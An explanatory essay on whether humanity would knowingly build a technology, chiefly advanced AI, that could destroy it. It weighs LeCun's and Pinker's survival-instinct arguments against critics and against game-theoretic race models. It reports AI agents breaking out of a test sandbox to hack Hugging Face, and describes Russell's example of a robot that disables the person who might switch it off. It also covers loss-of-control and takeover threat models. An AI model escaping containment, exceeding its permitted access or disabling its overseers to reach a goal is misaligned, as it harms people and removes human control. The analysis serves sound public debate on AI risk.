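# Would Humanity Knowingly Build a Technology That Could Destroy It?

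## What the question asks

People often argue that humans will never build anything that could kill everyone, because they want to live. The argument applies to any sufficiently powerful technology, whether an engineered disease or an advanced AI. Rich Lowry (2026) made a version of it in *Will AI destroy humanity?*, a newspaper column published in September. He starts with the "Terminator" films, in which an AI called Skynet gets control of America's nuclear weapons and tries to destroy humanity with them. Lowry writes that we are "unlikely to be foolish enough" to hand such weapons to an AI, having seen how that film ends.

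He may well be right about who should hold the launch codes, but he uses this to argue that AI catastrophes are implausible in general, and the point is too narrow to support that conclusion. Even if no government ever gives an AI control of its missiles, a company might still build an AI that can do terrible harm without them.

The word "we" also changes meaning as the column goes on. When Lowry says "we" have seen the film, he means more or less everybody. By the end, "we" are the Americans, whom China might overtake, and he doubts that anyone can stop AI development because he would not trust a deal with China to slow research. But if good sense were enough to keep people from building a technology that could destroy them, it would restrain the Chinese too.

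So the sentence contains several claims. Whether it is true depends on what counts as destroying humanity, what it means to do so knowingly, and who decides. The column also credits a film with making the disaster less likely, which implies that imagining a disaster can help prevent it.

### What counts as destruction

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the second case, people survive but can never recover, for instance because they live under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

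This is a very high bar. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers the possibility that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He sets a lower bar for most of the paper, defining "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A disaster could kill more than a billion people and easily meet that test, yet not be an existential catastrophe because the survivors could rebuild.

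Bostrom also words the worst case slightly differently, as the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent ruin of its potential. The extinction half of his wording would not apply if machines killed every human and carried on thinking, because intelligent life from Earth would still exist. A definition based on human extinction would cover that case.

Much of the argument in 2026 is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The researcher Jacob Coxon warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" when resigning from the AI developer Anthropic that September, Lowry reports. Others expect superintelligence to solve humanity's largest problems. The book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines what people mean by the word and whether such a system could bring the benefits they expect. It finds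 too little reason to think that a system able to resolve major human problems is close.

The definition covers only what a superintelligence could do, not what it would do. A person can therefore set out to build one without intending a catastrophe, and this is true of nearly everyone who wants to build one, so the word "deliberately" needs some care.

### Three senses of "deliberately"

A person might build a destructive technology in order to cause destruction. Another might want the technology for its benefits and build it despite believing that it has a real chance of causing a catastrophe, which is knowingly accepting a risk. A third might never find out whether the danger exists, because finding out would be inconvenient or because the question never came up. In ordinary speech, people can describe any of the three as "doing it deliberately" or not, depending on who is making the accusation.

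Criminal lawyers have faced much the same confusion. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state legislatures, grades guilt by mental state, according to whether a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. Under New Jersey's statute, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), people act purposely when it is their "conscious object" to cause a result.

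The teaching site LawShelf uses an example to distinguish killing purposely from killing knowingly. Wilma bombs a plane to kill Fred and Betty, and all one hundred people on board die. She killed Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she did not want the others to die but knew they would. Few people would think much better of her for this distinction, but it shows that someone can knowingly commit a mass killing while aiming at something else.

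The legal vocabulary can mislead here. Under the Code, a person who "knowingly" causes a result is practically certain that it will happen, as Wilma was. Someone who knowingly accepts a risk has no such certainty. The closer legal category is recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But it only partly fits, because it requires the risk to be unjustifiable. A developer who accepts a danger will usually say that the benefits justify it or that the alternative is worse, and critics dispute this.

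In September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Hubinger leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, a company that builds the technology. Someone with that estimate could take the job to reduce the risk, so his working there does not show that he is indifferent to the danger. But he has considered the possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

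Failing to look is harder to define, because people do it in different ways. Some never ask. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He credits luck for humanity not having drawn one so far, and describes its strategy as hoping that the urn contains none. Other people have heard the warning and put it aside. Oliver (2026) writes in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* that when a threat is big enough, people carry on as though it did not exist, and describes Londoners who go on reading their books while the news carries estimates of a one-in-ten chance of destruction. Under the Code, failing to notice a serious risk that one ought to have noticed is negligence. A person who has heard the estimate and stopped thinking about it falls somewhere between negligence and acceptance.

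The claim that nobody would deliberately destroy humanity is close to true if it means that nobody has destruction as an aim, though Bostrom expects that a few people would do it even at high cost to themselves. The claim is much less obvious if it means that nobody would accept a real chance of destruction to get something they want. It also doesn't rule out destruction by people who have not looked into the danger. The argument that people wouldn't destroy humanity because they want to live tends to seem plausible because of the first case, but is then applied to the other two.

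### Who would be deciding

The wish to live can be a wish for individual self-preservation, meaning one's own continued life, or for species survival, meaning the continued existence of humanity. Someone can care a great deal about one and little about the other. A parent who would die to save a child puts the next generation ahead of their own survival. An eighty-year-old who takes excellent care of their health may have no strong feelings about whether humanity survives to 2200.

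The two wishes lead to the same choice only if the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill the person choosing. Extinction within ten years, which Hubinger worries about, would kill most people now alive. A technology that makes extinction likely in a hundred and fifty years threatens nobody now alive, so a person with an ordinary fear of death could build it without fearing for their own life. The plentiful evidence that people cling to life is therefore evidence about individuals, and is not enough to show that humanity will protect itself.

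For humanity to knowingly build a technology that could destroy it, humanity would have to be able to make decisions, among other things. But it is not an agent and has no preferences of its own. A very large number of people, companies and governments each choose for their own reasons, and no person or body is in charge of securing humanity's survival. Saying that "a species that wants to survive would never build this" treats the sum of all those choices as if one careful person had made them.

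Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes it by three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved. People and states also act from a wide range of motives, prominently money, power and status. Even a near-unanimous wish to survive could still leave tens of millions of people who do not share it, and the wish alone would not stop them from acting.

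It matters who is being told to hold back. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace of AI development, US Vice President JD Vance answered on a podcast: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes Vance at length, including his concession that Amodei's fears are sincere. The advice is reasonable for one company, which can stop, but whether the technology comes to exist depends on whether every capable company and government stops, and none of them controls that. Vance partly acknowledges this difficulty, adding that if "the cat is out of the bag", developers should build defenses instead.

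### When an idea is available

Lowry thinks the "Terminator" films have done some good, because people who have seen the disaster on screen will avoid it. Others worry that once people have imagined a terrible invention, somebody will try to make it. Both views depend on the idea being "available", a word that can mean quite different things.

Calling an invention "available" may mean only that somebody has thought of it, that people know it is feasible, or that the idea comes to mind quickly and often. The second sense depends on physics and engineering as much as on what people think. Superintelligence is certainly available in the first sense, and after the resignation at Anthropic it was available in the third. Its feasibility is disputed. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the writer Cal Newport describes a "tsunami of media attention" and denies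 that anyone knows how to build such a machine, or whether one is possible. Hubinger must think otherwise, since an estimate above 10% for extinction by AI implies at least that much chance that somebody builds an AI capable of it.

A technology can also be feasible without being prominent. Bostrom imagines a world where a physicist discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery can be assembled into a nuclear bomb. On the day of the discovery, only the physicist knows this. That world is in far more danger than one where everyone is discussing a bomb that can't be made.

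Prominence has the best-known psychological research behind it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It is usually reasonable, because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

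In their most famous test, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter in English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people thought first place was more likely for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as it came third. In another study, people estimated how many different committees of a given size one could form from ten candidates. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. But small committees are easier to picture, and people's estimates fell as the committees grew.

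The same thing seems to happen with dangers. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues whose subjects thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. One obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders.

The letter result has held up. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists a successful repetition from 2016 with about 2,900 participants. The evidence is weaker for a related finding from "ease-of-retrieval" experiments, that people who have to list many examples of something, and find it hard, judge it less common than people who list only a few. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that selective publication can account for all 200 of the significant results it examined, and that the only preregistered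 repetition does not support the effect. So people do misjudge the letters, but the feeling of ease may not be what misleads them.

Another gap matters more for inventions that have never existed. Unlike letters or committees, human extinctions can't be counted, because none has happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely a one-off event is by how easily they can make up a story that leads to it from the present. They remarked that many readers must have found accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about it. This passage bears most directly on "The Terminator", but they offered it as an observation from everyday life, and none of their ten studies tested it.

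If Tversky and Kahneman were right, the shortcut makes a disaster feel likely when a person has seen a vivid film about it, and impossible when no story comes to mind. Lowry reasons somewhat like this when he finds it "hard to see the mechanism" by which a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that one compelling story can keep people from thinking of others. A person who pictures Skynet with its missiles may feel safe once the missiles are out of its reach, and never imagine any other danger.

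All of this concerns what people believe will happen, which is different from what they try to bring about. A film can make someone more afraid of nuclear war without making them any keener to start one. To pursue an invention, a person needs to want it, have the means, and think it might work. Prominence could plausibly affect that last belief, and perhaps the wanting too, but the letter experiment is no evidence of either. Lowry ends with the opposite worry, that we will "scare ourselves into forswearing transformative technology".

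Some people, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, believe the wish to survive would stop humanity from building a technology that could destroy it. Others answer that rivalry overrides this wish, that accepting the danger can be a reasoned gamble, or that some people do not put human survival first. People also disagree about whether imagining a terrible invention makes it more likely or helps to prevent it. That dispute concerns the harm that can come from spreading a general idea (an idea hazard) or from drawing attention to a danger that is already public (an attention hazard).

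## The view that the wish to survive would stop us

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put this view bluntly at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He called the idea of AI gravely threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous". An AI would run in a data center with an off switch, he said, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that he also saw "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years.

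LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now fear where it is heading. LeCun also expects machines to overtake people, so his view doesn't depend on AI staying weak. He disagrees with the other two partly about how people will behave when that gets close.

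### Jets and food processors

LeCun likes to compare AI with aircraft. He told the Paris audience that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he ridiculed the fear that somebody will switch on a superintelligence, get it slightly wrong and lose control at once. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping the tests, putting a thousand people in it and hoping it doesn't blow up, which he said would of course "be stupid."

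LeCun has a good point. Almost anyone can imagine a jet engine failing, but very few people can explain the engineering that prevents this. A layperson's inability to see how to make AI safe is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers can do it. LeCun also has a design in mind, in which builders would hard-wire an AI's objectives so that it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails. He thinks choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

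LeCun made this argument at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, on June 22, 2023. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes LeCun as saying in the debate, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." He also argued that if criminals misused AI, well-meaning people would have better AI to stop them with. Although he and Mitchell were on the same side, she thought AI would stay below human level for a long time and he did not. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Support was a few points lower afterwards, but the voting system had broken down and people voted later by email, so the shift is weak evidence.

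In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker draws a similar conclusion from the history of safety. He imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and his answer is "Don't build one."

Pinker then takes up a less far-fetched worry, that people will give a powerful AI a harmless-sounding goal and it will pursue that goal at everyone's expense. In the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including human bodies. Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they require engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine and "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it, and a machine that can work out how to rewire brains but not what its instructions meant.

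Pinker argues that real engineers develop a technology gradually, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated very high numbers of deaths in factories, homes and transport. As people came to value life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs, and these death rates have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker again writes that nobody builds complex technology to achieve one goal regardless of the consequences, and notes that even his food processor has a safety guard.

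This argument is better than an appeal to the survival instinct, because Pinker can point to a century in which people made dangerous things safer and can explain how they did it.

Neither man has changed his mind much. LeCun, who now has his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Three months earlier, AI agents from the developer OpenAI had hacked the website Hugging Face. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

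Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one about paperclips. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In November, Pinker (2026) answered him at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishing AI safety from AI doom. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, finds that the two disagree less than their tone implies, since both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

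### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People want to survive.
2. They will see the danger in time.
3. Those who see it control whether anyone builds the thing.
4. Stopping costs them less than going on.

Therefore nobody will build it.

The wish to survive is enough to stop us only if people see the danger in time, those who see it can stop the work, and they are willing to give up what they would lose by stopping. If the danger only shows once the machine is running, sensible people who want to live would still build it, even if they could stop without losing anything. If the people who see the danger are junior employees, or live in a different country from the developer, the developer can carry on despite their objections. A chief executive who sees the danger and has the power to stop may still go on if stopping means losing the company, or giving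 up a cure for a disease that is killing someone they love.

Most people want to survive, which seems to be this view's safest premise. How much the few exceptions matter depends on what it takes to build the technology. They may not matter at all if it takes ten thousand engineers and a national budget, but they matter a great deal if one person can build it with a laptop.

LeCun's "if you realize" skips the question of whether anyone will realize the danger in time. His "you" treats the person who notices the danger and the person who decides what to do about it as the same person, and his "just" suggests that stopping would require no sacrifice.

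People who think rivalry overrides the wish to live mostly dispute the premise about control, since a developer who stops cannot make the others stop. They often also dispute the premise about what stopping would sacrifice, because a developer who stops may lose to a rival. Those who regard building a dangerous technology as a reasoned gamble accept that the builders can see the danger and could stop, but argue that continuing is worth the risk. Others reject the first premise, pointing to people who do not put human survival first. The disagreement over whether imagining a disaster helps prevent it is partly about whether people will see the danger in time. Direct critics of LeCun and Pinker have also concentrated on that premise.

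### Would people see it in time?

In a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate anyone because it never had to evolve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered them in an online exchange with the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can disable that person first, then the plan most likely to deliver the coffee includes disabling the person. The robot needs no survival instinct to arrive at this plan. An engineer who checked it for malice or ambition would find neither, and might well conclude that it was safe.

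Pinker accuses Russell of arguing in a "two-step", first imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then pointing out that it must have safeguards. Russell lists five ways people will manage the risks, and Pinker takes these as reasons the fears were misplaced from the start.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes noticed the same confusion in the Munk Debate. Fires rarely spread through whole cities now because cities have fire departments and fire codes. One person might conclude that fire is no threat to cities, and another that it is a serious threat, which is why cities pay for fire departments. Similarly, LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it, so some of the disagreement is only about words.

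Byrnes thinks LeCun sees extinction by AI as roughly like every human jumping off a cliff at the same moment, which would end humanity but which nobody campaigns against because it isn't going to happen. On this reading, LeCun expects ordinary people and institutions to avoid extinction by AI without special laws or a special field of research. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks LeCun's design for an obedient AI would produce machines that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". If he is right, a builder could follow the design in good faith and switch on a dangerous machine, believing it was safe. LeCun's plan for dealing with criminals would also fail, since nobody would have a powerful and obedient AI to send after them.

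The history of aviation is less comforting than LeCun suggests. TIME's editors noted, beside his comparison, that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. Pinker's falling death rates have the same origin, because engineers can't learn from accidents until they happen. Both histories show people improving a technology after it has killed some of them. They are weak evidence about a technology whose first serious failure could kill everyone, unless smaller failures come first and people learn the right lesson from them.

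The break-in at Hugging Face may be a smaller failure of this kind. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents coordinating to break out of their test environment and hack the site. Pinker expects engineers to test a machine before they hand anything over to it, but this failure happened during a test. LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have held the agents. But he also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, though in 2023 he was asking people to trust experts to keep AI safe. The argument depends on a prediction of what the people actually building AI will do, and "totally preventable" describes only what competent people could have done.

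Pinker's dilemma about engineers who are both gifted and idiotic also depends on people understanding whatever they can make. The AI developer Connor Leahy, in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, compares his work to "poking something in a Petri dish" rather than writing code. Someone can be very good at growing a thing without knowing quite what they have grown, so this can go wrong even if nobody involved is an idiot.

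Anyone who plans to stop when AI becomes dangerous has to notice when that happens, which is hard if they underestimate how fast AI is improving. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's record of doubting that AI would improve much. In 2022, models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome this, and they did, while Pinker expected them not to. In 2023, Pinker doubted that ChatGPT would improve exponentially, and Alexander argues that this now looks mistaken too. A person can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about safety. But Pinker has thought about minds for his whole career and still repeatedly underestimated the next model, so people who plan to stop in time may also misjudge when AI has become dangerous.

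Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is the most important part of the disagreement for technical experts to argue about. Some people fear a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it almost at once. LeCun calls that utterly impossible. Christiano has some sympathy with him about the most extreme versions, but in 2023 he put the probability of a takeoff lasting only months at more than 10%. Aircraft designers had decades, whereas an AI developer in such a takeoff would have a few months to recognize the danger, persuade everyone who mattered and stop the work, all while the AI was improving.

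### Would they stop?

In a Twitter exchange in the spring of 2023, LeCun wrote that the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a good way to make such machines safe, and so nobody would deploy them. Christiano thought this implied an unreasonably low estimate of the risk, but he also thought critics were conflating the claim that there is no threat with the claim that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". He took LeCun to be saying something closer to the second, that the problem looks manageable, so we should carry on and reconsider if things look bleak.

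The second story can fail even if the warning comes early, because someone still has to act on it. Christiano doubted that other people shared LeCun's confidence that institutions such as Meta would definitely stop.

LeCun's own remarks about Anthropic give some reason to doubt this view. He calls its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded" about the danger, and says that some of the worried people inside AI labs suffer from "paranoia". Even if he is right, Amodei still believes the danger is real. If people don't build technology they think is unsafe, Amodei should have stopped, but Anthropic is still building AI. LeCun could reply that suspecting a danger is different from realizing that it is there, and that Amodei would stop if the evidence became clear. That may be so, but the evidence would have to become clear soon enough. Amodei may also think that others would go ahead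 without him, or that the benefits justify the risk, and in either case the wish to survive would not be enough to stop him.

The argument is right that almost nobody wants to build a machine they are certain will kill everyone, and LeCun, Pinker and their critics all agree that nobody should. If people do mean to stop when they see the danger, they have a reason to want somebody looking for it and somebody with the power to stop the work. Christiano expected the "see the threat and stop" story to make clearer how much support already exists for measuring the risk and for institutions that can slow development down. Pinker's history fits this well, since regulators as well as careful engineers helped bring the death rates down, and people have held back a few dangerous technologies altogether.

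In Paris, LeCun instead opposed regulation meant to stall AI development and said it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". Without such regulation, each developer must judge the danger of its own machine and decide whether to stop while its competitors carry on.

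## The view that rivalry leads people who want to live to build it

Suppose two companies could each build a superintelligence, and each project has an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. If one company goes ahead, the risk is 10%. If both do, the chance that humanity survives both projects is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the risk is 19%.

A company that expects its rival to go ahead faces a 10% risk even if it stays out, and joining adds only 9 points. If nine other companies were already building, a tenth would raise the risk by about 4 points, from 61% to 65%. Each of the ten could truthfully say that stopping would make little difference, yet together they would have created a 65% chance of killing everyone, including themselves.

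Every company here sees the danger perfectly well and wants to survive, but none of them controls whether anyone builds the thing.

These sums are correct only if the risks are independent. If both companies use the same method and it has a hidden flaw, the second project adds less than 9 points. If having a rival makes both companies hurry, the second project adds more.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

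Whether a company joins also depends on what it would gain. Suppose it values its own death at 0, surviving as the only owner of the machine at 130, surviving when both companies or neither has one at 100, and surviving when only the rival has one at 60. Multiplying these values by the chance of survival gives the company's expected payoffs. The values are invented, but they show how the choice changes as the risk grows.

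| What the companies do | 10% risk per project | 30% risk per project | 50% risk per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| It builds and the rival stops | 117 | 91 | 65 |
| Both build | 81 | 49 | 25 |
| It stops and the rival builds | 54 | 42 | 30 |

When the risk is 10%, the company does better by building, whether or not its rival does. If the rival stops, building gets it 117 instead of 100, and if the rival builds, it gets 81 instead of 54. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 81 each, though each would have got 100 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a nuclear arms race as an example. A country loses 1 by building the weapons and takes 2 from its opponent if it gets them first. A country that builds alone gains 1 while its opponent loses 2, but if both build, each loses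 1.

At 30%, a company gets less by building alone than it does if both stop, so neither wants to build if it is sure the other will stop. But if its rival builds, a company gets 49 by building and only 42 by stopping, so a company that doubts its rival builds anyway. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing course alone.

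At a 50% risk, the company does better to stop even if its rival builds. With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk per project passes about 23%, and above 40% the company stops whatever its rival does. So the wish to live affects what people do if they believe the danger is great enough. LeCun's claim that "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" is right for a 50% risk but not for a 10% risk, which most people would surely call dangerous.

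Researchers disagree about which game the actual race resembles. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries deciding whether to speed up work on AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks. When being first is worth more than the perceived risk of hurrying, both countries tend to hurry. They can then get stuck because neither can slow down alone without losing out, even though both would gain by slowing down together. When the perceived risk outweighs the advantage of being first, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

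In the model by Abraham and colleagues, however, exactly one country always builds the AI. The countries choose how fast to go, but they cannot choose to prevent the technology from being built, which is the option that matters most here.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts with the claim, made by people who want America to race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that is about to lose has a reason to attack the leader's data centers before the project is finished. A machine that can defeat a superpower's military could also defeat its owner, if the owner loses control of it. Even an obedient machine would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. A state that understands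 these risks would prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected others to.

This is a good reply to people who expect a decisive advantage. It is a much weaker reply to a government that expects better AI to make it only somewhat richer and stronger, because nobody goes to war to prevent that.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that both games can appear in the same model. Two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear losing the race more than they fear the catastrophe, both race. If they fear the catastrophe more, each pauses provided the other does, and if they fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In a fourth, lopsided case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind it races because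 the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up.

In this model, states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and more so if they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Their choice also depends on how dangerous they believe it is, so a government that agreed with LeCun would race however great the danger really was.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, though they concede that the room for one currently looks limited. Two of the seven work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also report the opposing case from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, and argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage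 to China". The fear is that one side will stop while its rival keeps building, and Vance was asking Anthropic to accept that outcome when he told it to stop building Frankenstein.

### Seeing the other side stop

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to suggest that each company would like to slow down if its rivals did. The answers are consistent with a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will, but they are weak evidence because nobody was offering such a pause and neither man gave anything up by favoring one.

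In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As the leading firm's technology advances, there is a growing danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they go on earning from what they have built. Only the leader's technology affects the danger, so a firm that is behind can keep catching up without adding to the danger, at least until it draws level.

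If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. Beyond a certain point, a firm whose rival has stopped faces more danger from going further than the extra profit is worth. A firm that reaches this point can stop, confident that its rival will notice and stop too.

Rivalry raises this limit. In one example, two firms that always split the market evenly stop improving their technology when the rate of disaster reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If better technology also wins a firm a larger share of the market, the limit can rise to 0.8. The limit rises because the firms have more to gain from each further step, not because they are more reckless or know less about the danger.

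The danger is much worse when news travels slowly between the firms. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps going, unaware, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If that takes long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms were willing to stop. At moderate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster news can initially make things worse, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

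One limitation is that these firms count a disaster only as lost income. Executives who fear for their own lives, or for everybody else's, should be willing to stop sooner. On the other hand, both firms know exactly how dangerous each step is, while the people running real AI companies disagree about the danger.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that America and China are speeding up their race while acknowledging that it could end in a global catastrophe, although standard investment theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain. Tan explains this by modeling the race as a contest to get in first, in which the losses from failure can far exceed the money invested.

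### How many rivals, and what they know

Developers can also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

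In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its enmity, which ranges from 0, when it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Write *s* for the level of precautions, *µ* for the maximum skill, *e* for enmity and *n* for the number of teams. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* to the team, because its AI works with probability *s*, and a working AI is worth *e* more to it than a rival's would be. But the cut also makes a disaster *ε* more likely if the team wins. Since each team has a one in *n* chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each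 team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

When maximum skill and enmity are both 1, two teams choose precautions of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least about one another. These are the risks of disaster at full enmity, according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

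| Teams and maximum skill | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, maximum 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, maximum 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, maximum 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival does the same. At full enmity, the leader's precautions equal the size of its lead, so a leader ahead by 0.1 wins with a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, don't react in these ways because they can't tell whether they are weak or have a close rival. Raising the maximum skill lowers the risk, because skill then decides more of the race and cutting precautions gives less of an advantage.

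Adding teams raises the risk except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, having more teams makes it more likely that the winner is highly skilled, and a highly skilled team has little need to skimp on safety.

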